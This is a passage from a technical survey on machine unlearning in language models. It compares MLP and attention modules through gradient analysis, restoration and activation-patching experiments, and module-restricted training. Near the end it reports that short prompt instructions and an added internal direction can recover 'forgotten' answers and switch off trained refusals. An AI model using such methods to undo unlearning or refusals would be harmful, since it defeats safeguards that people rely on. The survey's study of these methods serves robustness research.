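The audit also tested whether the MLP changes alone could produce the medical improvement. Adding only those changes to the original model reproduced more of the gain than adding any other family of changes the researchers tried. But random subsets of the full update, matched for size, sometimes came close to the chosen families or did better, so the MLP changes may have worked well largely because there were so many of them.

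So 67% or 81% is a sensible default expectation for unlearning, and a share a few points higher would mean little. The comparison is imperfect because unlearning runs are usually shorter and gradient ascent pushes a model away from its training data.

### Small gradients in the query and key matrices

Attention does not respond to training as a single unit. The query and key matrices affect the output only by changing how a head distributes its attention, so their gradients pass through the softmax. Take one head at one position. Let $s_j$ be its score for position $j$ before the softmax, $a_j$ the resulting proportion of attention, and $u_j$ the amount by which the loss $L$ would rise per unit of extra attention to $j$. The chain rule gives

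$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = a_j\Big(u_j - \sum_k a_k u_k\Big).$$

The bracket compares position $j$ with the head's current average. If the head gives almost all its attention to one token, that token accounts for almost all of the average, so its bracket is close to zero, and every other token has an $a_j$ close to zero. All the gradients are then small, even if the loss depends heavily on what the head copies. They are also small when the head spreads its attention over tokens whose content has the same effect on the loss.

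This bottleneck does not affect the value and output matrices. Their gradients depend on the content the head copies, and a head that puts 99% of its attention on one token still copies that token's content at nearly full strength.

A two-token example shows the size of the effect. The derivatives of the proportions with respect to the scores form the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(a) - aa^\top$. Its largest eigenvalue is 0.5 when the head splits its attention equally and 0.0198, about 25 times smaller, when the split is 99% to 1%. *MSign* (2026), a paper on keeping language model training stable, derives a general upper bound of twice the attention on all tokens but the top one, which is 0.02 for the 99% to 1% split.

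Sharp attention can still have large gradients, though. *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (2025) considers a softmax whose scores are divided by a temperature $T$. Lowering $T$ sharpens attention but also increases the factor of $1/T$ in the derivative. At low $T$, a tiny change in two nearly tied scores can move most of the attention from one token to the other. Large query and key vectors have a similar effect in an ordinary transformer, because they magnify small differences between tokens.

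Small query and key gradients would lower attention's share of the update under plain gradient descent. They could also keep the query and key matrices out of any selection based on gradient size. Gradient size matters less under Adam, because Adam divides each weight's update by the size of that weight's recent gradients. The exceptions are gradients that fall to around $\epsilon$ or keep changing sign.

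### Weight growth under gradient ascent

The most direct evidence that unlearning can change MLPs more than attention comes from Garg and colleagues. Their theorem on unlimited growth in a plain MLP classifier has a short proof. If $z_j$ is the classifier's score for class $j$, its loss on an example of class $y$ is

$$L = \log\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq y} e^{\,z_j - z_y}\Big).$$

For this to go to infinity, the score of some wrong class must exceed the correct one by an unlimited amount, so the scores must grow without limit too. They are the product of the last weight matrix $W_L$ and the vector $a$ that enters it, which means that

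$$\lVert z\rVert \le \lVert W_L\rVert\,\lVert a\rVert.$$

If $a$ stays bounded, $W_L$ must grow without limit; otherwise, the gradient for $W_L$ becomes unbounded. This happens because the gradient's size is proportional to both the length of $a$ and the error in the predicted probabilities, which does not shrink to zero under ascent. Ordinary training avoids this problem because the error does shrink. A further theorem extends the gradient growth to earlier layers, under assumptions that prevent gradients from vanishing during backpropagation.

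Neither theorem includes attention, so neither predicts that MLPs will grow faster. Extending the classifier result to a language model is also uncertain, because the theorem requires the loss to go to infinity. Llama and Phi models rescale the residual stream to a standard size just before the final matrix, and LoRA runs usually freeze both the rescaling and that matrix. This bounds the scores, so the loss can become very large but not infinite. The difference in growth between MLPs and attention therefore has to be measured.

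Garg and colleagues measured how weight changes were divided between MLP and attention layers in Phi-1.5B, a small Microsoft model, while unlearning 20 TOFU authors through gradient difference with rank-4 LoRA. Over 1,000 iterations, the MLP norm rose to 280 times its initial value, or 245 times with FILA, which starts the adapters in directions important to the forget set. Attention norms grew much less. Attention gradients rose from 15 to 850, while MLP gradients reached about 100,000.

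A growth factor does not measure each module type's share of the update, which depends on the actual size of the changes in both. The growth factor also depends heavily on the starting value, and a LoRA update starts at zero. Suppose the starting value was the norm after the first step. Over 1,000 steps of Adam at a constant learning rate, $B$ would grow about 32-fold if its gradients had random signs and about 1,000-fold if their signs never changed. A 280-fold rise lies between the two. The researchers used AdamW, so the MLP norms may have grown faster mainly because the MLP gradients were more consistent in sign, rather than much larger.

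To limit the growth, the team passed each MLP adapter through a bounded function, replacing $W_0 + BA$ with

$$W = W_0 + \sin(\omega BA), \qquad \omega = 100,$$

where the sine acts on each entry separately. On the same task, ordinary LoRA had achieved a forget quality of about $10^{-15}$ and reduced model utility from 0.52 to 0.28. The sine version achieved 0.94 and kept utility at 0.52. In a separate set of five runs, its forget quality averaged 0.72, which is still very high by comparison.

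Bounding the weights may not fully explain this striking improvement. The sine allows each weight to change by up to 1 in either direction, far more than the size of a typical weight. It also turns a low-rank update into a high-rank one, so the adapter can make more varied changes. Tanh is also bounded, but it reached a forget quality of only 0.34 in the main comparison and 0.02 in another.

The team left attention unbounded because its weights and gradients had grown far less than the MLP's. The sine barely slowed the growth of attention's gradients, yet the method still worked, so that growth probably did not cause ordinary LoRA to fail.

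### The most-changed weights in a multimodal model

*MMUNLEARNER* (Huo, Yan and colleagues, 2025) mapped the weights that changed most when the multimodal model LLaVA-7B unlearned what certain invented people looked like. With gradient ascent and NPO, these weights were mainly in the MLPs of the middle layers and the attention modules of the early and middle layers.

The team's own method concentrated its weight changes more, with peaks in the MLPs and attention modules of the middle layers. It applies forgetting updates only to weights whose squared gradient is at least as large on the forget data as on data the model should preserve. This restriction was set before training began, so it influenced where the changes occurred.

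Huo and colleagues relate their map to earlier research on multimodal models, in which attention in the early layers transfers visual information and MLPs in the middle layers store and combine information. This resembles the storage-and-transfer account. But attention in the middle layers also changed a lot under all three methods, which a simple division between storage and visual transfer does not obviously explain.

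The gradient ascent and NPO runs also had little success, each reducing accuracy on image questions about the people to be forgotten only from 45.8% to 43.2%. Accuracy on text questions about the same people, which should have stayed the same, fell from 38.4% to 32.5% with gradient ascent and 33.6% with NPO. So the map for these two methods shows where weights moved during runs that damaged textual knowledge more than the visual knowledge they targeted. A text-only model has no image information to transfer, so its early attention might change much less.

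### A sparse mask over extraction heads and MLPs

Guo and colleagues mainly studied edits restricted to selected modules, but they also trained masks to see which parts of a model an edit would use. One mask, which could choose from all the modules, was trained to replace 16 facts from CounterFact while preserving other facts and ordinary text prediction. The researchers kept about six million of the weights it switched off and counted how many fell in each of three groups. The total sizes of these groups fit the matrix dimensions of Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model.

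The groups were the extraction heads, the fact-lookup MLPs and the *extraction MLPs*, which directly affect the answer's score instead of supplying information for later modules to extract. In the table, density is the percentage of available weights that a mask switched off.

| Group | Weights in the group | Switched off by the free mask | Density, free mask | Density, mask limited by causal tracing |
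|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction heads | 27.4 million | 358,918 | 1.31% | 0.37% |
| Extraction MLPs | 1,027.6 million | 1,198,211 | 0.12% | 0.48% |
| Fact-lookup MLPs | 1,130.4 million | 1,174,939 | 0.10% | 0.35% |

The unconstrained mask switched off weights in the extraction heads at about 13 times the rate it did in the fact-lookup MLPs. The two groups of MLPs still contained 87% of the switched-off weights in the table because they are so much larger. They held nearly 99% of all the weights in the three groups, so the mask switched off attention weights far more often than chance would predict.

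Guo and colleagues take these counts as evidence that editing without localization modifies extraction more than fact lookup. The gap is large for the heads but small between the two groups of MLPs, at 0.12% against 0.10%. The group sizes may exaggerate the result for the heads. The researchers picked individual heads for their strong direct effect on the answer, but counted whole MLPs, including thousands of neurons that probably have nothing to do with these 16 facts. A few relevant neurons would hardly raise the density of such a large group.

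The last column suggests that the attention result is fragile, because a different set of available heads was enough to remove the 13-fold difference. For that mask, the researchers allowed only modules that causal tracing had ranked highly, which contained 30% of the extraction-head weights, 30% of the extraction-MLP weights and 36% of the fact-lookup weights. The mask switched off about the same share of the available weights in heads as in fact-lookup MLPs, and a larger share in extraction MLPs.

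The three groups also account for only about 2.7 million of the roughly six million weights in the free mask, so more than half were elsewhere in the model. The mask was trained for editing, where the model has to learn a new answer, and was penalized for using many weights. An unlearning run has no such penalty and, under Adam, begins by moving almost every weight. The mask also sets weights to zero, so the size of each change depends on how large the weight was.

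Research on image classifiers gives another reason to doubt that a mask shows where knowledge is stored. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) studied unlearning one class of images in ResNet-18, a small image network. On CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, the later parts of the network had about 92% of the squared gradient before any mask was applied. Training with a mask of supposedly important weights, with a random mask or with no mask changed similar parts of the network and left similar amounts of information about the class recoverable. Extraction heads act directly on a language model's answer, so a mask may select them because their gradients are large, regardless of where the fact is stored.

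## Undoing changes part by part to see which ones cause the forgetting

A weight can move a long way during unlearning without contributing to the forgetting. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, which the softmax turns into a probability. To a first approximation, the change in a logit $z$ is

$$\Delta z \approx \sum_w \frac{\partial z}{\partial w}\,\Delta w,$$

so a weight's movement matters only as far as the logit is sensitive to that weight. Suppose an MLP coefficient is zero on all of the forget set's questions. Unlearning could then rewrite the matching value vector completely, and the answers to those questions would stay the same. Large changes can also cancel each other out.

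Some of the changes unlearning makes to a model may be unnecessary for forgetting. In *Not Every Change Is Necessary*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained copies of unlearned models to behave more like the original model on other text, while keeping the target answers suppressed. The copies' internal vectors generally moved closer to the original model's, and forgetting hardly changed.

To find out which changes cause the forgetting, researchers can put one part of the original model back into the unlearned model and see whether the knowledge returns.

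### The restoration experiment

In 2024, Hong and colleagues undid the changes from unlearning part by part in Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B. They chose ten concepts that each model had learned well, such as Harry Potter and Star Wars for Llama, and diabetes and the Olympic Games for OLMo. They unlearned each concept using passages about it from OLMo's pretraining data and from an open replication of Llama's. The models had learned the facts about these concepts in pretraining, unlike the facts about TOFU's invented authors.

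The team unlearned the concepts with gradient difference and with *direct preference optimization* (DPO). DPO is a loss on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and NPO derives from it.

Unlearning might have worked by changing the MLP coefficients, the value vectors or the attention outputs. The researchers restored each of these separately, in five consecutive layers at a time. They restored the value vectors by putting back the original weights, and the coefficients and attention outputs by copying in activations, the numbers the original model computes while it runs.

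They measured success with the *Knowledge Recovery Score* (KRS), which is one minus the ratio of two errors:

$$\mathrm{KRS} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(z_{\text{restored}},\, z_{\text{original}})}{\mathrm{MSE}(z_{\text{unlearned}},\, z_{\text{original}})}.$$

MSE is the mean squared difference between two models' logits, averaged over the next 30 tokens and ten questions per concept. A score of 1 means the restoration brought back the original logits exactly, and 0 means it made no difference.

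For example, with a vocabulary of three tokens, the original model might give logits of 8, 3 and 1, and the unlearned model 2, 5 and 1. The top token changes from the first to the second, and the squared differences add up to 36 + 4 + 0 = 40. If a restoration produces logits of 6, 5 and 1, the first token is on top again. The squared differences from the original then add up to 4 + 4 + 0 = 8, so the score is 1 − 8/40 = 0.8.

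The researchers also ran a stricter version in which they held the other two parts at their unlearned states in the restored layers and all later ones. In the first version, restoring attention in one layer can change the coefficients in later layers, because the model recomputes them from the restored residual stream.

| Restored part | Score when later layers recompute | Score with the other parts held fixed |
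|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | below 0.001 | very small |
| Attention outputs | above 0.3 and 0.4 | about 0.08 in Llama, 0.2 in OLMo |
| MLP coefficients, last two or three layers | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more |
| Coefficients and attention outputs together | above 0.9 | – |

Restoring the value vectors did not recover the forgotten knowledge in any layer of either model. Restoring attention outputs began to help around layer 15 in one range and layer 27 in another, and restoring coefficients began to help around layers 20 and 29. Hong and colleagues concluded that unlearning leaves the knowledge in the value vectors essentially intact and changes how the model retrieves it, mostly through the coefficients of the last few MLPs. They suggested that training alters retrieval because doing so changes behaviour faster than rewriting the stored knowledge would.

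Even at face value, this result does not show that changes to the fact-lookup MLPs caused the forgetting. The storage-and-transfer account places fact lookup in early and middle MLPs, at the subject's position. The last few MLPs are more like the extraction MLPs that Guo and colleagues identified, which act directly on the answer's score. The result appears to support half of the account only in that the MLPs' stored content seems to survive.

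The team also tested DPO, gradient difference and two versions of NPO for side effects. As training continued, the models' answers became less like their original answers, both on the target concepts and on 50 unrelated questions. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the late coefficients, which would affect every topic. That is plausible, but they did not test it by restoring the coefficients on the unrelated questions.

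### What the recovery score leaves out

The score is based on squared errors, so partial recovery looks more complete than it is. At a score of 0.8, a fifth of the squared error remains, which means the typical logit error is still 45% of its original size. At a score of 0.3, it is 84%.

In the example above, logits of 10, 5 and 3 would score only 0.7, even though they would produce exactly the original probabilities. This is because the softmax ignores a constant added to every logit. The score also covers every token in the vocabulary, not only those that express the forgotten fact. Changes in tone or phrasing therefore affect it, and some of the recovery may have little to do with Harry Potter or diabetes.

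Hong and colleagues did not restore the final output matrix or the normalization layers, because their weights before and after unlearning had a cosine similarity above 0.999. A cosine of 0.999 still allows a change of about 4.5% of a matrix's norm, which isn't obviously negligible in fine-tuning. But restoring the coefficients and attention outputs together gave a score above 0.9, so the unrestored parts probably mattered little.

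### Restoring weights and restoring activations

A more serious problem is that the experiment compares two different kinds of restoration. Restoring an original value vector brings back only that vector, while restoring an original coefficient also brings back the effects of all earlier computation in the original model.

Coefficients depend on the residual stream as well as on the gate and up matrices, so copying in the original coefficients undoes the effects of changes to those matrices, to attention and to every earlier module at once. Copying in the original attention outputs has the same problem, because they also depend on the residual stream.

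As in causal tracing, a module can look important when its restored activations only pass on a signal from earlier layers. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore swaps a module's weights and keeps the input the same. Its experiments tested instruction following, not unlearning. The weights that seemed to carry the new ability were in shallow layers, and attention heads in the middle layers mostly gathered and routed the signal for that ability.

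A fair comparison for unlearning would restore the gate and up matrices as weights, then the down matrix, then the four attention matrices. The gate and up matrices hold two-thirds of a Llama block's MLP weights. If restoring them brought the knowledge back, MLP weights would be responsible for the forgetting even though the value vectors were intact. The finding about coefficients therefore distinguishes between parts of the MLP as much as between MLPs and attention.

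The near-zero score for value vectors is also weaker evidence than it looks. Let $m$ be the original coefficients and $D$ the original down matrix, whose rows are the value vectors, and let asterisks mark the unlearned model. The difference between the two MLP outputs is

$$mD - m^{*}D^{*} = (m-m^{*})D + m^{*}(D-D^{*}).$$

Restoring the value vectors removes only the last term. If unlearning has pushed the relevant coefficients in $m^{*}$ close to zero, this term is tiny no matter how much the value vectors have changed. The restoration would therefore fail in the same way whether unlearning had left the vectors unchanged or had rewritten them and also pushed their coefficients close to zero.

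The high score for coefficients is better evidence that unlearning left some value vectors largely intact. In that test, the MLPs combined the original model's coefficients with the unlearned model's value vectors, and most of the original output returned, so the value vectors in the last two or three layers must still work much as they did before. The test doesn't show this for the early and middle layers, where the fact-lookup MLPs should be, because the original model's late coefficients already reflect whatever its earlier layers had looked up.

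### Late restoration brings the answer with it

By the last layers, the original model's activations usually contain its answer. Copying enough of them into another model will make that model output the same answer, regardless of what knowledge its own weights store. Restoring the entire residual stream after the last block would give a score of almost exactly 1 by construction. Restoring only the coefficients of the last MLPs is a smaller intervention, but it has some of the same effect.

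In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem with a model that had never learned the facts. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on all the TOFU authors and another on the retain set only. The second copy correctly predicted 61% of the answer tokens about the authors left out of its training. When they replaced its residual stream at the current position in a single layer with the first copy's, accuracy rose to 100%, although the later layers had never been trained on these authors.

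A high recovery score is therefore not enough to show that the unlearned model still has the knowledge. Hong and colleagues would have needed a control that copied the same coefficients into a model never trained on text about Harry Potter, and no such version of Llama-2 exists. Their experiment still shows at which points on the path to the output the two models' computations differ enough to change the answer.

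### How an attention change becomes a coefficient change

The stricter test holds the coefficients fixed, which removes the main way attention could have caused the forgetting. Attention's low scores on this test, 0.08 and 0.2, may therefore understate its role.

Chen and colleagues give a formula for this in their work on unnecessary changes. Write the stream after attention as $u = x + A(x)$ and the stream after the MLP as $x' = u + F(u)$, where $F$ is the MLP. If $\theta_A$ stands for the attention weights, then to first order

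$$\frac{\partial x'}{\partial \theta_A} = \big(I + J_F(u)\big)\,\frac{\partial A(x)}{\partial \theta_A}.$$

The identity matrix $I$ is the direct route, in which the change in the attention output goes straight into the residual stream. $J_F$ is the derivative of the MLP's output with respect to its input, and it gives the indirect route through the MLP. For a small change $\delta$ in the attention output, the indirect part is

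$$J_F(u)\,\delta = \sum_i (\nabla m_i \cdot \delta)\, v_i.$$

The value vectors $v_i$ stay the same, and only the coefficients change. Chen and colleagues deal with this in their own unlearning method by updating attention first and then recalculating what the MLP needs.

Suppose unlearning changes only the attention weights in the last block. The new attention output lowers the right answer's logit by 1 directly and by another 4 through its effect on the MLP's coefficients. If researchers restore the attention output but keep the coefficients at their unlearned values, an error of 4 out of 5 remains, and the score is 1 − 16/25 = 0.36. If they restore only the coefficients, an error of 1 remains, and the score is 1 − 1/25 = 0.96. The coefficients appear to cause nearly all of the forgetting, even though all of it came from the change to the attention weights.

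Hong and colleagues noticed this connection, writing that the restored attention outputs also helped to restore the final layers' coefficients. Attention scored above 0.3 in the version of their test where later coefficients could respond and much less in the version where they could not, so most of its measured effect probably passed through MLPs. In the imaginary case, though, attention would have scored 1 when the MLP could respond. The much lower real scores suggest that attention changes in any one group of five layers were not the only cause.

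The two scores in the imaginary case add up to 1.32, so they overlap, like the transplant effects that Ko and colleagues measured. *A Deafening Silence* (2026), which studies accidental forgetting during ordinary fine-tuning, describes the same problem with freezing modules. Freezing attention prevented 43% of this forgetting in a model with 410 million parameters and 30% in one with 1.4 billion, but those figures include attention's effects on later parts of the model.

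### Copying from the unlearned model into the original

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, avoid much of the difficulty by copying in the opposite direction. They insert the unlearned model's residual stream into the original model, one layer at a time, at the positions where the model predicts the answer. If the original model can still produce the answer from that stream, the unlearned model must have encoded the answer at that layer.

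They also do the same with a comparison model trained without the forget set. The *erasure ratio* at a layer is

$$\frac{\text{drop in the answer's log-probability with the unlearned model's stream}}{\text{drop with the comparison model's stream}},$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. One of their test models had learned through DPO to answer "I don't know", and one of the facts it was supposed to forget was that an author wrote historical fiction. At layer 13, the comparison model's stream lowered the answer's log-probability by 1.299 and the unlearned model's by only 0.299. Unlearning had therefore erased 23% of what this layer encoded. Across all layers the figure was 21%, while a method that translates the internal vectors directly into tokens had put it at 80%. Unlearning had apparently put the fact into a form that this simpler method could not read but the original model's later layers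 could.

The results suggest that unlearning can remove some knowledge. In Llama-3.2-1B, the average score on TOFU was 0.52 for gradient difference, 0.62 for NPO and 0.69 for DPO with "I don't know" answers, using the settings that did best on other measures. These scores are all more than halfway to 0.77, the researchers' suggested cutoff for calling a model erased, but none reaches it.

Even a score of 1 would not prove that the fact was erased, because Lee and colleagues copy the residual stream only at the position where the model predicts the answer. If unlearning had only stopped the extraction heads from bringing the fact to that position, the score would be high even though the subject's position still encoded the fact.

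They also compared four places within each layer to copy from. Copying from the residual stream after the whole layer had the largest effect everywhere, and its lead grew in later layers. All earlier contributions accumulate there, so this result is expected and does not show whether attention or the MLPs supplied the knowledge.

### Recovering answers through the prompt

Changing the prompt tests whether an unlearned model still has the knowledge without borrowing anything from the original model's computations. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, first measured how much each token $x_i$ in a prompt $x$ contributes to an answer $y$:

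$$C(x_i, y) = \mathrm{LP}(x, y) - \mathrm{LP}(x \setminus \{x_i\}, y).$$

LP is the answer's average log-probability per token, and the second term leaves out $x_i$. The *key tokens* are the ones that contribute most. The researchers compared these tokens before and after unlearning with six methods, including versions of gradient difference and NPO, in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B.

On questions about recent news, the models relied on roughly the same key tokens as before unlearning in 70% of the cases where they still answered correctly, but in only 35% of the cases where they no longer did. The figures were 50% and 28% for the Harry Potter books, and 24% and 18% for multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. One model originally answered correctly that nurses in Scotland had accepted a 6.5% pay rise. After unlearning, it answered 7% and no longer relied on tokens such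 as "rise" and "Scotland".

The measurement deletes tokens rather than reading attention weights, so this result may not reflect a change in attention. An MLP that responded less to "Scotland" would also make the token matter less. Key tokens also depend on the answer the model gives, so a model that gives a different answer may rely on different tokens for that reason alone.

The recovery experiment is more informative. Zhang and colleagues added a short instruction to the prompt, such as "Your answer should focus on How, Northern", and tried different combinations of the original key tokens. This recovered 51% of the forgotten answers about news and 31% of those about the books, compared with 34% and 15% when they sampled several answers to the unchanged prompt. The 54% recovery on hazardous biology is harder to interpret, because repeated attempts at a multiple-choice question will sometimes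 succeed by luck.

The added instruction doesn't contain the answer, and the weights are still those of the unlearned model, so much of the knowledge must have remained in them, as expected if unlearning had suppressed it. But the instruction could have worked by redirecting attention, raising MLP coefficients, or both, so the result doesn't show which weights caused the suppression.

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* reports an even simpler reversal, which adds a single direction to the models' internal vectors. The researchers first used DPO to make Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B refuse questions about two TOFU authors. This mainly altered the internal vectors in later layers, leaving those in early layers largely unchanged. They then derived a direction from the difference between the models before and after unlearning. Adding it back recovered 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma.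 One direction could hardly contain all the separate answers about two people, so it more likely switched off the refusal and let the models use facts they still encoded.

These results agree with Hong and colleagues' finding that much of the effect appears late in the model. The results do not show that late weights caused all of it, since small early changes can grow as they pass through later layers.

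### Which facts resist unlearning

In *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found that facts that depend heavily on late MLPs are hard to suppress. One might expect the opposite if unlearning works mostly by adjusting the last MLPs. Before any unlearning, they traced the *circuit* behind each TOFU answer, meaning the connections between modules that contribute most to it.

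Facts that were easy to unlearn relied more on connections among early and middle MLPs, while hard ones relied more on late MLPs connected directly to the output. One characteristic connection for the hard facts ran from an MLP into an attention head. Their circuits also spread over more connections and reused the same few less often.

The team then used the circuits to choose new forget sets. Averaged over four methods, including gradient difference and NPO, a measure of unlearning success was 57.8 on TOFU's standard forget set, 61.1 on a set with easy circuits and 43.7 on one with hard circuits.

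Both findings could be true. Unlearning may change an answer most easily through the late MLPs, but it may also have to change more late connections when the answer reaches the output through many of them. However, the circuits describe how the model produced its answers before unlearning, and Cheng and colleagues did not restore any connections afterwards to see which changes had made the model forget.

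## Training only MLPs or only attention: direct comparisons

Restoring parts of an unlearned model shows where its computations changed. Another way to compare MLPs with attention is to train only some modules, freeze the rest, and measure how well the model forgets. Several teams have applied the same unlearning method to different sets of modules in pretrained language models. Most got better results from training MLPs than from training attention, but the MLPs usually had more trainable weights, and the runs rarely did equal damage to the model's other abilities.

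### Early blocks of OLMo-7B

*SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Agrawal and Huang, 2025), which describes an entry to an unlearning competition, reports the most detailed comparison. The organizers had fine-tuned OLMo-7B to memorize invented creative documents, personal details of invented people and some real documents. Entrants had to make the model forget roughly half of this material and keep the rest.

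Agrawal and Huang began with causal tracing. Restoring the residual stream in blocks 0 to 5 brought back the correct answers, so they focused on those blocks. They then trained different sets of modules for eight epochs, using gradient difference with a retain term whose weight increased when the loss on the retain set rose. In the table, "knowledge" is the share of questions the model answered exactly right, and "completion" measures how closely its continuations of passages matched the originals.

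| Modules trained | Forget-set knowledge | Retain-set knowledge | Forget-set completion | Retain-set completion | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLPs and attention, all blocks | 0 | 0.341 | 0 | 0.743 | 0.391 |
| MLPs and attention, blocks 0–5 | 0.147 | 0.946 | 0.237 | 0.896 | 0.410 |
| MLPs only, blocks 0–5 | 0.292 | 0.839 | 0.467 | 0.952 | 0.477 |
| Attention only, blocks 0–5 | 0.614 | 0.958 | 0.542 | 0.946 | 0.472 |

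Agrawal and Huang conclude that training only the MLPs is the most effective strategy. After MLP-only training, the model could still answer fewer than half as many of the forget-set questions as after attention-only training, and its MMLU score was almost the same.

But training both kinds of module in the same blocks cut forget-set knowledge in half again and kept more of the retain-set knowledge (0.946 against 0.839). It also had the best overall competition score of the four runs, 0.467 against 0.353 for MLPs only. The main advantage of training only the MLPs was on MMLU. The original model scored 0.509, about 26 points above guessing. Training both modules lost 38% of that margin, and training only the MLPs lost 12%. MLP-only training also kept slightly more of the retain-set completions. The better choice therefore depends on whether general ability or the other facts the model had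 memorized matter more.

Even the gap between MLPs and attention is hard to interpret, because the MLP-only run also lost more retain-set knowledge. If the model scored close to 1 on everything before unlearning, as the organizers intended, training only the MLPs removed 4.4 points of forget-set knowledge for every point of retain-set knowledge lost, and training only attention removed about 9. On completions, the order reverses, with ratios of about 11 for MLPs and 8.5 for attention. These ratios are rough, since the first facts removed may be the easiest to remove without losing retain-set knowledge, but they leave open whether a longer attention-only run would have matched the MLP-only run.

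Training either module alone did not unlearn the data very thoroughly. The competition also used a membership inference attack, which aims to identify whether a given text was in a model's training data, and scored models by one minus the attack's accuracy. The MLP-only model scored 0.010 and the attention-only model 0.005, so the attack was right about 99% of the time. Training both modules raised the score to 0.217.

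Agrawal and Huang describe their approach as updating early MLPs. Their final competition entry scored 0.964 on a combined measure of forgetting and retention, up from 0.572 for the eight-epoch MLP-only run, but its MMLU fell to 0.275, barely above guessing. They suspect overfitting, because the organizers' private dataset was about twice as large as the public one. The small MMLU loss in the table, by contrast, comes from a run that had not finished forgetting.

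The choice of blocks also put attention at a disadvantage. In the storage-and-transfer account, the extraction heads are in later blocks, so attention-only training on blocks 0 to 5 could not change them. The experiment therefore compares early MLPs with early attention, and training the extraction heads might have given a different result.

### Adapters in GPT-Neo

*Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (Cha, Cho and colleagues, 2024), published at ICLR 2025, reached a similar conclusion with LoRA. The researchers unlearned text that GPT-Neo models had memorized in pretraining, using forget sets of 32 passages of 200 tokens each. A run succeeded if, within 20 epochs, the model reproduced the passages no better than text it had never seen, on two measures.

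The module comparison used the 125-million-parameter model and adapters of rank 32. Adapters on only the query and value matrices, a common choice for ordinary fine-tuning, did not meet the criterion in time. Adapters on the MLPs raised the success rate considerably, with or without the query and value adapters. Even adapters on all four attention matrices succeeded less often than adapters on the MLPs.

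Some of this may come from the number of trainable parameters. GPT-Neo has the older MLP design, with two matrices and $4d$ neurons. At rank $r$, an adapter on an attention matrix has $2dr$ trainable numbers, and one on an MLP matrix has $5dr$:

| Matrices with adapters | Trainable numbers per block | Total in GPT-Neo-125M at rank 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Query, value | $4dr$ | 1.2 million |
| Query, key, value, output | $8dr$ | 2.4 million |
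| Both MLP matrices | $10dr$ | 2.9 million |
| Query, value and both MLP matrices | $14dr$ | 4.1 million |

The two sets of adapters that succeeded most often were also the two largest. The MLP adapters had 2.5 times as many trainable parameters as the query and value adapters, so comparing those two gives only weak evidence about where the passages were stored. Comparing the MLP adapters with the adapters on all four attention matrices is more informative, because the MLP adapters had only 25% more parameters.

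The deadline also matters because a set of modules could fail simply by learning slowly at the learning rate Cha and colleagues used for this dataset, 0.0002. In their early experiments with gradient difference and LoRA, more epochs or a higher learning rate could produce enough forgetting but greatly reduced general ability. Attention adapters might therefore have met the criterion after the deadline, with unknown side effects.

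The loss and starting point also had a large effect. With rank-16 adapters on the query, value and MLP matrices, gradient difference raised the model's perplexity on general text from 17.8 to 129.4 (lower is better). The team's bounded loss, combined with FILA, raised it only to 24.0. A ranking of modules under one loss may not hold under another.

### Where attention does as well as MLPs

MLPs are not the better target in every comparison. In *Dissecting Language Models*, an early pruning study, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) tried to remove coding ability while preserving performance on other text. They ranked neurons by how active they were on code relative to other text, then set the top ones to zero in 50 steps of 2%. They did this separately for MLP neurons and for attention "neurons", meaning the individual numbers that a head passes to its output matrix.

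They recorded the largest gap each version reached between the accuracy lost on code and the accuracy lost on other text. In OPT-1.3B, the gap was 59.6 points when pruning MLPs and 28.4 when pruning attention. Pruning MLPs also produced the larger gap in Galactica-1.3B (52.4 against 41.7) and in RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words (58.3 against 41.5). But in Pythia-1.4B, the gaps were 46.2 for MLPs and 46.6 for attention.

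Pruning has no learning rate, which removes one source of unfairness from the comparison. But an MLP has $4d$ units to choose from, four times as many as an attention module, so pruning can be more selective in the MLP. Coding is also a broad skill, and Pochinkov and Schoots warn that their results could depend on the task.

Pythia models also showed little difference in a more recent test with gradient-based unlearning. In *Data-Free Privacy-Preserving for LLMs via Model Inversion and Selective Unlearning*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) added 500 records of personal data to the training text of three Pythia models, repeating each record 10 to 100 times. Their unlearning loss made the private tokens less likely and the surrounding words more likely. LoRA adapters on MLPs, on attention or on both removed the data about equally well at all three sizes, from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

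This is a success for attention-only training, especially since attention adapters in Pythia have at most 60% as many trainable parameters as MLP adapters of the same rank. But the target may have been too easy to show a difference between the two. In the main experiments, rank-4 MLP adapters cut the rate at which the 1.4-billion-parameter model reproduced records exactly from 21.4% to zero, so attention-only training could at best match that result.

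Training only attention can also be enough to unlearn facts. *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say* (2025) placed small trainable adapters inside attention, either after the query and key matrices or after the value matrix. Both versions unlearned the targeted facts while keeping most of the model's other knowledge.

These successes are consistent with the storage-and-transfer account, under which attention-only unlearning can suppress a fact. Both studies measured only outputs, so they cannot rule out suppression.

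Another option is to train both MLPs and attention, in full or in part. *Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning on Transformers* (2025) scored attention heads and groups of MLP weights together and updated only about a tenth of them. On a TOFU task with ten authors to forget, this raised NPO's forget quality in Llama-2-7B from 0.0014 to 0.27 and slightly improved model utility. With gradient difference, forget quality stayed near zero. In separate tests on older models, no single layer stood out as crucial, and the paper suggests that the best place to unlearn may depend on the task. By contrast, Garg and colleagues gained almost nothing from adding their bounded adapters to attention as well as MLPs.

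### Differences between matrices in the same module

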